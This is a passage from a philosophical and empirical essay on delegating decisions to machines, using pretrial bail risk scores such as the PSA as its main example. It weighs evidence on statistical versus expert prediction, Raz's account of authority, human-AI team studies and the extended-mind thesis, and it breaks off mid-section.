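# Delegating Decisions to Machines and the Loss of Independent Human Judgement

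## What independent judgement is and what it means to delegate a decision

To delegate a decision is to let another person or a machine carry out some or all of the steps that lead to it. People did this long before computers. Patients leave a diagnosis to a doctor, and ministers leave a first draft to their officials. In recent decades, people have delegated parts of decisions about loans, medical scans and criminal defendants to statistical software, and chatbots have since extended the practice to almost any question a person can type. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

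Some philosophers fear that people who hand over enough of their thinking will lose the ability to judge for themselves, and they extend this fear to societies and even the human species. Their opponents answer that machines often decide better than people do, or that they extend human judgement much as writing did. The two sides are frequently talking about different things. A radiologist whose skills have declined has suffered a different kind of loss from a country where nobody can check what computers produce, and evidence of the first is not yet evidence of the second. It helps to break one ordinary decision into its parts before taking up this debate.

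### One decision, seven steps

A judge must decide whether a person charged with a crime goes home before trial or waits in jail. In American federal courts, the Bail Reform Act of 1984 governs this decision, and *Release And Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings*, a U.S. Department of Justice guide for prosecutors, describes what the judge has to settle.

1. *Framing the question.* Some courts choose between release and detention. Others, as the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Pretrial* guidance points out, have the staff to supervise people at home, so the judge can pick among several conditions such as electronic monitoring or reporting in person.
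2. *Choosing the aims.* Congress did most of this in advance. The defendant should come back to court, other people should be safe, and any conditions should be the least restrictive that achieve both.
3. *Gathering facts.* The judge looks at the charge, the weight of the evidence, family ties, employment, criminal history and past court appearances.
4. *Predicting.* How likely is this person to miss a hearing, or to hurt somebody?
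5. *Weighing.* How much risk justifies jailing someone whom no court has convicted? The conditions need only "reasonably assure" appearance and safety, and no number comes attached to "reasonably".
6. *Choosing.* The judge orders release on a promise to appear, release on conditions, a short temporary detention, or detention until trial.
7. *Answering for the choice.* A judge who detains someone must give written findings of fact and written reasons.

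The steps are less orderly in real hearings. A late fact about a job offer can make the judge reframe the question, and many judges probably weigh and predict at the same time. But the steps can be separated, and a machine can take over one of them while a person does the rest.

### What changes hands

Judges delegated work before they had computers. In federal court, a pretrial services officer collects facts about the defendant for the judge and may recommend release or detention. Software that fetches a criminal record does a small part of the officer's job. The judge gives up little by relying on it, except that she may not notice what the search missed.

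A machine that supplies a prediction takes over more of the decision. The best documented case is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, a scoring system that several American states and many counties use. Researchers built it from about 750,000 past cases, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which trains courts to use the system. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists the nine factors the system uses, including the defendant's age, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed hearings. The system produces a score from 1 to 6 for the chance of failing to appear, another from 1 to 6 for the chance of a new arrest, and a flag that marks a raised chance of arrest for a violent offence. The scores don't take account of the defendant's job or family or the strength of the evidence, so the judge has to consider those herself. Somebody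 also decided that the system should predict arrests, rather than convictions or the harm that a month in jail does to the defendant. That choice frames part of the judge's decision, and she can easily miss it if she sees only the number.

Relying on a recommendation delegates more of the decision, because the weighing has already been done. The PSA produces scores, not recommendations. Each local court system writes a table, the Release Conditions Matrix, that matches those scores to conditions of release. APPR's *Guide to the Release Condition Matrix* advises the local policy team to fit the table to statutes, local policies and available resources. A judge who simply follows the matrix has therefore delegated her weighing to the committee that wrote it, and the computer only delivers the committee's answer. More generally, a good deal of what looks like deference to machines is deference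 to the people who configured them.

Suppose next that a county released everyone below a certain score without a hearing. The machine would then make the choice, and the judge could answer for it only by pointing to the threshold. APPR stresses that under the PSA the final decision always stays with the judge. That is true on paper, but a judge who signs every recommendation unread has also handed over the choice, without any change in the rules.

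The last thing anyone could delegate is the aims of a decision. A system given that role would decide for itself how much a missed hearing matters compared with a lost job or a frightened neighbour. No human would then hold a standard for calling the result a mistake, as someone still does in every other kind of delegation.

### Rival conceptions of judgement

Judgement is deciding what to believe or do in a case by weighing reasons, when no rule alone settles the matter. This plain definition leaves most disputes open. Philosophers and economists disagree about what judgement requires, and the answer determines which of the seven steps a machine could ever perform.

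Economists offer the leanest account. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, treat recent AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap, and keep the word "judgement" for the work of finding out what each outcome is worth. Someone picks an action $x$ without knowing the state of the world $\theta$. A prediction $s$ sharpens the odds of each state, and the best action solves

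$$\max_{x \in X} \int u(x,\theta)\, dF(\theta \mid s)$$

The machine supplies $F(\theta \mid s)$, the probability of each state $\theta$ given the prediction $s$. Judgement means working out $u$, the payoff of each action in each state. Textbooks usually take $u$ as given, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that a person has to spend time and effort to do this.

In an invented bail example, one judge thinks that releasing someone who then commits a crime is four times as bad as jailing someone who would not have committed one. She should therefore detain a defendant when the chance of a crime exceeds 1 in 5. Her colleague thinks it is nine times as bad, so his threshold is 1 in 10. If both receive the same well-calibrated prediction of 15 per cent, she will release the defendant and her colleague will detain him. Algorithms can predict crime better than a bail judge working alone, but better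 predictions would not settle the judges' disagreement about how bad each mistake is.

The model also implies that a more accurate forecast of the state doesn't change the decision until someone has worked out which states favour the risky action. Suppose a safe action has a certain payoff of $S$, while a risky one yields either a high payoff $R$ or a low payoff $r$, with probability $v$ of yielding $R$ in any given state. Until someone has worked out which states yield $R$, the risky action has the same expected payoff, $vR + (1-v)r$, in every state, so the probabilities of the states cancel out.

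On this view, good judgement consists of accurate prediction and sound weighing, and neither is in principle limited to people. The authors assumed in 2019 that only humans could do the weighing, but they had in mind AI that sorted images and flagged fraud. A present-day chatbot will produce a weighing of reasons on request, though it is a separate question whether the weight given to each reason is anyone's own.

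Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, gives a far more demanding account of judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He contrasts judgement with reckoning, the manipulation of symbols or data without any commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. Judgement for Smith is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and fitted to the situation. A being that judges has to direct itself at the world, tell things from representations of them, distinguish the actual from the possible and the impossible, and care about these differences because something is at stake. Software that computes a risk score meets none of these conditions, and it would produce the same number from the same nine entries if the defendant did not exist.

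Smith grants that people often fall short of the ideal too, and a tired judge on a crowded morning may do little more than reckon. Someone deciding where to use a machine therefore needs to know how often people exercise judgement and how bad the errors are on each side, which a definition doesn't provide. Smith also gives no test for sorting tasks that need judgement from tasks that need only reckoning. Some thinkers would reject the division. Hobbes called reason "nothing but reckoning", and for a strict utilitarian the right act is the answer to a very large calculation. People also tend to define the higher faculties as whatever machines cannot yet do. Eighteenth-century observers took feats of mental arithmetic as a mark of genius, and calculation came to be seen as drudgery only after machines could do it. That doesn't show Smith is wrong, since people may have learned from machines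 what they valued all along, but his definition alone will not settle which steps a court should keep.

Mark Coeckelbergh brings in politics, which Smith leaves out. In *The Political Philosophy of AI* (2022) he draws on Hannah Arendt, who held that people acquire judgement by dealing with one another as citizens and by imagining how a question looks to someone else. In this tradition, a bail judge has to consider the views of the defendant, the alleged victim, and the people living where the defendant would return. Such judgement is rare among humans too. Arendt's account suggests, though Coeckelbergh does not say so himself, that technical questions need reckoning while political ones need judgement. Estimating whether a person who has missed two hearings will miss a third looks technical. Deciding which risk score leads to an ankle monitor is political, and in counties that use the PSA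 a committee makes that decision in advance for all defendants.

Smith and Coeckelbergh also expect judgement to erode for different reasons. Smith worries that people will be so impressed by reckoning that they come to expect only reckoning of each other. Coeckelbergh points to the systems' opacity and statistical authority, which leave an official little choice but to accept the output.

### Why independence is not isolation

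Independent judgement is judgement that a person can form, defend and revise without anyone telling them the answer. It is part of the wider idea of autonomy, or self-rule. Bengio and colleagues divide autonomy into authenticity (having values and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation) and agency (being able and free to act on one's choices). Competence, which includes understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports both. Fears about delegation are mostly about losing competence. Bengio and colleagues add that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in people's interactions with AI, which makes any effect hard to measure.

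Philosophers who hold relational accounts of autonomy reject the idea that an independent judge consults nobody. Rini (2023), in *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps*, finds Kant's account of self-rule too individualistic and turns to later writers. Simone de Beauvoir held that one person's freedom depends on other people's, because a choice outlasts the chooser only if others take it up. Stephen Darwall argues that other people's demands need not be an outside control on a person, since she can make the same demands of herself from a standpoint she shares with them. Rini goes further and holds that nobody can decide anything from a point of view outside a set of shared practices and mutual understandings.

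A judge can change her mind after listening to defence counsel, reading the officer's report and looking at the score without giving up any independence. Her judgement is independent if she can explain what the score leaves out in this case and what would have led her to decide otherwise, even when she follows the score exactly. If she can only say that the score was high, she has deferred, meaning that she has adopted a view because of its source. Deference is often sensible, as when sailors rely on tide tables without recalculating them, but it is different from independent judgement.

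On the relational view, relying on others is normal, which makes delegation less alarming. But the view also makes delegation more alarming in another way, because if a person's judgement depends on people who ask her for reasons, it could weaken when they stop asking, however hard she practises alone.

### Capacity, skill and practice

A judge who has followed a machine's score every day for a year may still be able to decide without it, so having the capacity for independent judgement is different from exercising it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, draw a related distinction between cognitive offloading and cognitive surrender. Offloading is using an external aid, such as a shopping list, to reduce mental work, and it can be beneficial while the user keeps control of the evaluation. Cognitive surrender, a term from Shaw and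 Nave, is adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Both terms describe what people do while using a tool. Finding out whether they have lost the capacity to decide alone requires testing them without the tool. Freire and colleagues consider it an open question whether reduced practice leads to lasting loss, and for whom.

A skill is also different from a basic ability. Reading a criminal record for signs of flight risk is a skill, which is narrow, learned, and likely to decline without practice. Working memory, the ability to hold a few items in mind while doing something with them, is a basic ability that hundreds of skills depend on. A judge could get much worse at reading records without any change in her working memory. Headlines about AI and the brain tend to conflate the two, but a study that finds a decline in a single practised task does not show that a basic ability has declined.

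Deskilling is the loss of a skill, while never-skilling is the failure to acquire it in the first place. A judge who spent twenty years on the bench before the scoring software arrived can be deskilled. A judge appointed last spring, who has never decided a bail case without seeing a score, may never have developed the skill. Researchers can detect deskilling by testing the same person before and after the tool is introduced, but to detect never-skilling they must compare people who trained with the tool to people who trained without it. The remedies also differ, because a refresher course is meant for people who once had the skill.

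### Four claims that often run together

With these distinctions in place, "we are losing our judgement" breaks into at least four claims.

One is that individuals lose skills. It is a claim about unaided performance, and experimenters can test it task by task.

People can also stop using skills they still have, which is understandable because judging takes effort. In a formal model, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, find that people will hand some decisions to machines even where human input would have made the decision better. Disuse may well lead to decay later, but that claim needs its own evidence.

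A third claim concerns a society's capacity, which depends on more than its members' individual skills. A country can keep the capacity while most citizens lack the skill, as long as enough specialists have it and others can call on them. It can also lose the capacity without any individual becoming less skilled. This could happen in the courts if experienced judges retired, their successors never learned to work without the score, and courts stopped hearing arguments about what the score leaves out. Bengio and colleagues report a suggestion that individual effects could build up across institutions until they cross some threshold, but they call such possibilities highly speculative, with no method yet for detecting them.

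The most ambitious claim is that human beings become a different kind of creature, one that no longer judges. Evidence that people's skills are fading cannot establish this by itself, because the claim rests on a view of what human beings essentially are. Someone who rejects that view can accept all the evidence and still deny that this change is under way.

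## The case for delegation: machines often decide better

A judge who leaves her predictions to a scoring system may lose some of her skill at making them. She may still be right to do it, because the person waiting in the cell has more at stake than she does. Defenders of delegation usually have something like this argument in mind:

1. Decisions about release, treatment, lending or admission can do serious harm when they go wrong.
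2. For some of these decisions, a machine is more accurate and more consistent than the people who now make them.
3. Anyone who knowingly keeps the worse method, when the better one is available at a reasonable cost, causes harm that they could have avoided.
4. So for those decisions, refusing to use the machine does avoidable harm.

The moral argument for delegation is strong in simple cases. If a doctor misses 20 tumours in 100 and a machine misses 10, a hospital that keeps relying on the doctor must justify the ten additional missed tumours. But the argument applies only when the machine really is better and "better" is measured by what matters to the people concerned. Most of the serious objections are that one of these conditions isn't met.

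### Experts against formulas

The evidence on accuracy is much older than AI. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of men on parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his type of offence and whether he had held a job, and gave him a point for each favourable one. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points did. Burgess's method was right for 86 per cent of the men it marked as likely to succeed and 51 per cent of those it marked as likely to fail. The corresponding figures were 85 and 30 per cent for one prison psychiatrist, and 80 and 51 per cent for another.

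*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the same study a little differently, reporting that the psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure. On either account, a sum that any clerk could do was competitive with the judgement of trained psychiatrists. It also gave an answer for every man, while the psychiatrists left many cases undecided.

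The psychologist Paul Meehl framed the modern debate in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared two ways of combining facts about a person. A clinician thinks the facts over and forms an impression, while a mechanical method applies fixed steps to them. Researchers had made about 20 such comparisons by then, and Grove and Meehl say the mechanical method equalled or beat the clinicians in all of them.

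In a 1943 comparison, college counsellors predicted new students' grades from test scores, school records, personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the high-school record did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. In a 1941 comparison, a 30-item scale correctly predicted 90 per cent of the remissions among schizophrenia patients who had electroshock therapy, against 52 per cent for the hospital's psychiatrists. Many items on the scale were psychiatrists' own impressions of the patient, so the staff had noticed useful things, but adding up the items predicted remission more accurately than discussing the patients at a staff meeting.

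A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. Statisticians normally work hard to find the best weights, but Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that equal weights did nearly as well and often beat the experts. In his example of graduate admissions, the committee's ratings correlated at about 0.2 with the faculty's later opinion of the students, while an equally weighted sum reached nearly 0.5. People are often good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but much worse at applying that knowledge consistently.

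Grove later led a search for every comparison in health and human behaviour since the 1920s and found 136 studies. By Grove and Meehl's count, 64 favoured the mechanical method, 8 favoured the clinicians, and 64 came out roughly even. A study counted as favouring one side only if the gap was at least about as large as 60 per cent right against 50. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), the full report by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the average advantage of mechanical methods at about 10 per cent. No study gave the formula more information than the person, and most gave it less. Clinicians' experience made little or no difference. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common, so the researchers could not name a field in which people should expect to do better.

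In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout draw a "Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling" from such results. They hold that, given the same evidence, statistical rules are at least as reliable as human experts on problems of social prediction, and typically more reliable. Nearly half the studies were draws, however, so the results are less one-sided than this rule makes them sound. Grove and Meehl count the draws in the formula's favor because formulas are cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply an equation. The lower cost is a good reason for a hospital to use the equation, but a draw doesn't show that refusing to use it harms any patient.

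Consistency is a separate advantage. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise* (2021), use the word "noise" for unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be identical. They describe an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, and the typical difference was 55 per cent. These errors don't cancel out, because a customer who gets too high a quote goes elsewhere and one who gets too low a quote costs the company money. In the standard formula,

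$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

where bias is the average error and noise is the spread of the errors around that average. A fixed formula gives the same output for the same inputs, so it removes this kind of noise even if it is as biased as the people it replaces. The price is that its bias then falls on everybody in the same direction, with no other underwriter down the corridor who might have seen the case differently. The point also applies less well to chatbots, which can answer the same question differently on two occasions.

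### Whether the contest was fair

Recht accepts this record but questions what it proves. Meehl limited his comparisons to questions with a short list of possible answers and machine-readable facts, and he scored each method by its average performance over many cases. Recht argues that under these rules the statistical method wins almost by definition.

Suppose each person $i$ has recorded facts $x_i$, a prediction $p_i$ and an outcome $y_i$. A scoring function $S$ gives, say, 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The forecaster's result over $N$ people is

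$$S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} S(p_i, y_i)$$

When people have identical recorded facts, nothing in the record distinguishes them, so the best policy is to give them all the prediction that scores best for the group. If 20 out of 100 such defendants will miss a hearing, predicting that all of them will appear is right 80 times. A judge who knows that 20 will miss a hearing, and tries to pick them out without any further information, should expect to be right only 68 times. Past frequencies show which prediction is best for each group, as long as the future resembles the past. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the rules of evaluation implicitly determine which procedure is best.

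This explains the record more than it undermines it. A county that wants as few missed hearings as possible per thousand releases is well served by a method that does better on average. The average matters to a single person too. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette and can choose between a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and a revolver with five. He has good reason to care about the odds even though he will play only once.

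Recht's argument does limit what the evidence shows. Meehl himself thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, and someone has to decide what to record before any formula can run. Formulas have long predicted parole violations better than people have, but that doesn't show that formulas can decide what a parole system should do for the people in it.

### The bail studies

Bail seems an ideal test, since courts decide a huge number of cases and later learn whether each released defendant came back. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City cases and estimated that it could cut pretrial misconduct by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing misconduct.

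The obvious objection is that nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so we can't check the algorithm's decision to release someone the judge detained. Defendants who had similar records and were released may not be a reliable guide, because the judge may have seen something in the courtroom that is not in the record.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang use differences between judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the United States to give judges a risk score, and where cases are assigned to judges more or less at random. Among defendants below a given risk score, a strict judge releases some and a lenient one releases nearly all. The researchers trace how misconduct changes from strict to lenient judges, then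 extend the pattern to a hypothetical judge who releases the whole group. They compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that nobody looks unskilled merely for being lenient. The extension is an estimate, but other methods gave similar results, including one that extends the pattern only as far as the most lenient real judge and puts bounds on the rest.

Judges in this city often overrode the algorithm's recommendation. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent of the usual rate. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm.

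Another objection is that the algorithm predicts something measurable, which may not be what the court cares about. A judge might detain people for reasons that a misconduct rate doesn't capture. In this city, however, the law directs bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also got similar results when they counted only missed hearings, only new arrests, or only violent crime, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. This answers the objection fairly well for these courts, but less well for a law school that predicts first-year grades when it wants good lawyers, or for any court whose records show whom the police arrested rather than who committed a crime.

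Accurate predictions also don't determine what a decision should aim for, as with the two judges who set different thresholds for detention. The studies support delegating the prediction, but the whole decision only where somebody has already decided how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Where machines lead people now

Some of Meehl's limits no longer apply to current systems, which read ordinary text and write open-ended answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews how these systems compare with human experts. In 2023, specialists scored 65 per cent on GPQA, a new set of graduate-level science questions, while the best model scored 39 per cent. Models passed the specialists about a year later. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42 on new problems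 within the contestants' time limit. Official certification makes this result more convincing than most such claims.

Medical diagnosis is closer to the decisions at issue here, but the evidence is weaker. One AI system correctly diagnosed between 80 and 85.5 per cent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged 20 per cent. The physicians were generalists who could not search for information or ask a colleague, as they could in a clinic, and researchers linked to the system's maker ran the comparison. OpenAI's GDPval test used 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals who graded the work without knowing its source rated the best 2025 model's output as good as or better than a human expert's in just under half of the comparisons.

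Margondai and colleagues also list areas where people keep an advantage, including long projects, unfamiliar problems, learning from few examples and physical work. Robots complete only 12 per cent of real household tasks. The evidence for other items on the list is quickly going out of date. In RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, AI agents that are now old scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, and the humans scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024. The evidence for a human advantage on unfamiliar puzzles dates from 2025, and newer systems have closed much of that gap.

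The most important weakness for delegating decisions is probably that a machine's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. In the studies that Margondai and colleagues cite, language models tended to give a confidence of 80 to 100 per cent whether or not their answers were correct. When a system is equally confident about everything, its confidence doesn't help a supervisor see which decisions need a closer look, the way a doctor's "I'm not sure about this one" helps a colleague.

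These tests also have answer keys, which a loan officer or bail judge lacks when making a decision. Exam results are a reason to test a system on loan or bail decisions, but they don't replace that testing.

### Raz's test for authority

A good record is a reason to listen to a machine. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), a book about law and government, the philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for when people have a reason to obey. His "normal justification thesis" holds that an authority is legitimate over someone if she will conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by acting on her own view of those reasons. Raz added that the directives should be based on those same reasons and should replace her own weighing of them, rather than be one more consideration in it.

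A machine can pass the comparative part of this test, at least for some people. On Raz's view, a source can have authority over one person and not another, or on one subject only. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges would have conformed better to their legal duty by following the algorithm, but the best tenth would have conformed worse, so on Raz's view it had no authority over them.

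The requirement that directives rest on the right reasons is harder for a machine to meet. A federal bail judge aims, among other things, to keep the conditions of release as light as possible, and a score for missed hearings and new arrests ignores that aim. The score could therefore have authority over the judge's prediction but not over her order. If she follows a release matrix, any authority over the order belongs to the committee that wrote the matrix.

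Raz later added two conditions. First, people must be able to form a reliable belief about whether the authority passes the test. This rules out a secret formula with no published error rates, even if it is accurate. Second, the decision must be one where getting it right matters more than making it oneself. Philosophers disagree about how many moral and personal choices this excludes.

Some readers of Raz would say that a machine cannot have authority, because it doesn't intend to direct anyone. On this view, people consult a risk score as they would a barometer, but they don't obey it. That seems right, but it makes little practical difference. If a court orders its judges to follow the score, the directive comes from the court, and the thesis applies to that directive.

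### When to overrule a better machine

Simple arithmetic shows why Raz had a point in claiming that an authority's directive should replace one's own weighing, though the claim can look like a demand for blind obedience. Suppose a machine and a person each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The machine gets 90 right, the person gets 80 right, and they disagree on 24. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. Since the machine has ten more correct answers overall, it must be right in 17 of the disagreements and the person in 7.

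| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Machine wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If the person follows her own view every time they disagree, she ends up with 80 right answers and the machine has contributed nothing. If she always follows the machine, she gets 90. Suppose instead that she overrides it in $k$ cases and is right in a share $q$ of them. The total is then

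$$90 + k(2q - 1)$$

which is above 90 only if $q$ is more than one half. Her starting point is 7 out of 24, or 29 per cent, so overriding at random makes things worse. She has to recognise the cases where she is the one who is right. If she overrides eight times and is right in five of them, the total rises to 92. Perfect selection would bring it to 97.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. A judge who thinks a wrongful release is four times as bad as a wrongful detention is justified in detaining someone against the machine's advice if she is right more than one time in five. She is justified in releasing someone against its advice only if she is right more than four times in five. When to trust the machine therefore depends partly on the aims of the decision.

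Meehl gave an example in which a person should clearly overrule a formula. The formula gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but a researcher then learns that the professor has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Raz allowed for something similar. If exactly one of thirty numbers has a decimal fraction and their total is a whole number, a reader can tell without redoing the sum that the total is wrong.

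Clinicians often defend overriding a formula by citing the example of a man who is predicted to go to the cinema but has just broken his leg. Grove and Meehl think these clinicians are fooling themselves. Everyone can see the man's cast, and it is almost certain to keep him from the cinema. A parole board's sense that a man has changed is harder to verify and a less certain guide to what he will do. Grove and Meehl reason that if clinicians' overrides were right more often than not, clinicians would outscore the formula overall, but the studies show that they do not.

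The two authors also noted that many disagreements with the formula arise because a clinician weighs the ordinary facts inconsistently, without having noticed anything special about the case. A few good overrides could be hidden among the disagreements. They advised setting a high threshold for overruling the formula, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

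Angelova and colleagues found that the best judges and the others used the recorded facts in very similar ways and overrode the algorithm about equally often. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The two groups did not differ in years of experience, so a court can't find its best judges by seniority. It would have to record overrides and check how they turned out.

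### What happens when people and machines work together

As a compromise, many institutions have the machine advise and the person decide. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this arrangement by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' $g$, which measures them in standard deviations.

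People working with AI did considerably better than people working alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than whichever partner was better alone ($g = -0.23$). Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was the stronger partner ($g = -0.54$), and adding the AI raised performance when the person was stronger ($g = 0.46$). Neither explaining the AI's advice nor showing its confidence level made a significant difference.

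In one set of experiments, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent, so people's interventions lost four correct answers in every hundred. In an experiment with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own answer. If so, human review works best on tasks that people already do well. Where the law requires a human to decide, the machine is still worth having, since it raised people's accuracy on the reviews from 55 to 69 per cent.

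Results varied widely around this average, and most of the experiments used simpler systems than today's chatbots, as Margondai and colleagues point out. The losses also occurred only in tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than the better partner alone, though the gain could be due to chance. Results with professionals have also been mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which an algorithm's predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when they also had contextual information about the patient.

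In more than 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the person saw the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the machine in advance. In those, the combination did slightly better than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better, but with so few results the difference may be chance. Dividing the work fits the older evidence better than having a person review every answer, because in the older studies people noticed useful things and formulas combined them.

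A human reviewer helps only if she makes different mistakes from the machine. In the 100 cases above, she can correct at most seven of the machine's errors. Suppose that after years of working with the machine, her decisions become more like its decisions, so that she is still right in 80 cases but disagrees with it in only ten. The machine is then right in all ten. She would score the same as before if tested alone, but she could no longer correct any of the machine's errors.

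## The case for AI as a tool that extends judgement

Some philosophers think a tool can become part of the mind that uses it. If they are right, a person who thinks with a machine may be exercising her own judgement through it, much as a mathematician does with pencil and paper. A reviewer who comes to think like the machine has lost something if the two are separate judges, but may not have if the machine has become part of her mind.

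### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the video game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into slots. Rotating a shape mentally takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen by pressing a button takes about 300 milliseconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would call the implant's work part of her thinking. The button performs the same operation and differs only in being outside her skull.

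"The Extended Mind" concludes that location alone can't decide whether something is part of a person's thinking. When a part of the world does something we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the person's thinking. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

The Tetris case concerns a process, and Clark and Chalmers want to reach beliefs as well. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. The argument runs:

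1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind.
2. What makes stored information a belief is the role it plays in guiding what a person does.
3. The notebook entry plays that role for Otto.
4. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up.

Critics often reply that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark answers that one could equally say Inga believed only that the address was in her memory. Nobody describes her that way, because she simply uses her memory, as Otto does his notebook.

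The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is a version of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever does a certain job, regardless of what it is made of. Readers who think a belief needs something more, such as a particular kind of brain process, can reject that premise.

Clark and Chalmers count only some useful objects as part of a mind. Otto's notebook is a convincing case because he consults it whenever it is relevant, can get at the information easily, accepts what he finds automatically, and consciously accepted the information at some earlier time. They were unsure whether the earlier acceptance is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing.

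### Whether a chatbot qualifies

Some people now open a chatbot before almost any decision, and for them it meets the condition of constant use, while others consult it only now and then. Clark and Chalmers say that if someone often acts without checking his personal organiser, its contents count less clearly among his beliefs. Whether a chatbot meets this condition will therefore differ between people and probably between subjects, since a programmer may depend on a chatbot for code and never ask it about her children.

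Anyone with a phone and a signal can easily use AI. Outages sometimes prevent this, but Otto also can't read his notebook in the shower, and Clark and Chalmers think occasional gaps do no harm.

The trust condition, that a person automatically accepts what a resource returns, is harder to reconcile with the claim that AI extends judgement. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers expected the Internet to fail on several counts as part of a person's mind, unless the user was unusually reliant, skilled and trusting. Clark later ruled out Google on a mobile phone because people don't automatically accept its results. A chatbot gives one fluent answer where a search engine gives a page of rival links, and some users accept that answer immediately, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. The more readily a user accepts a chatbot's answers, the better it meets the trust condition, but the less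 she is judging what it tells her.

Otto avoids this problem because he decided what to write in his notebook, so he can trust it blindly today. Clark and Chalmers treated this past acceptance as optional. A chatbot's answer is usually new to the person reading it, so if she accepts it automatically, she has never weighed it. The exception is a chatbot that retrieves her own material. A bail judge who uses one to search her notes on past rulings is close to Otto, but asking it whether to detain the defendant in front of her is more like consulting a colleague.

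Even a colleague could in principle be part of her mind. Clark and Chalmers allow that a spouse may store some of a person's beliefs, and that a waiter may store a regular customer's beliefs about the customer's favourite meals. But these are again cases of storage, and they don't show that someone else's new judgement can be one's own.

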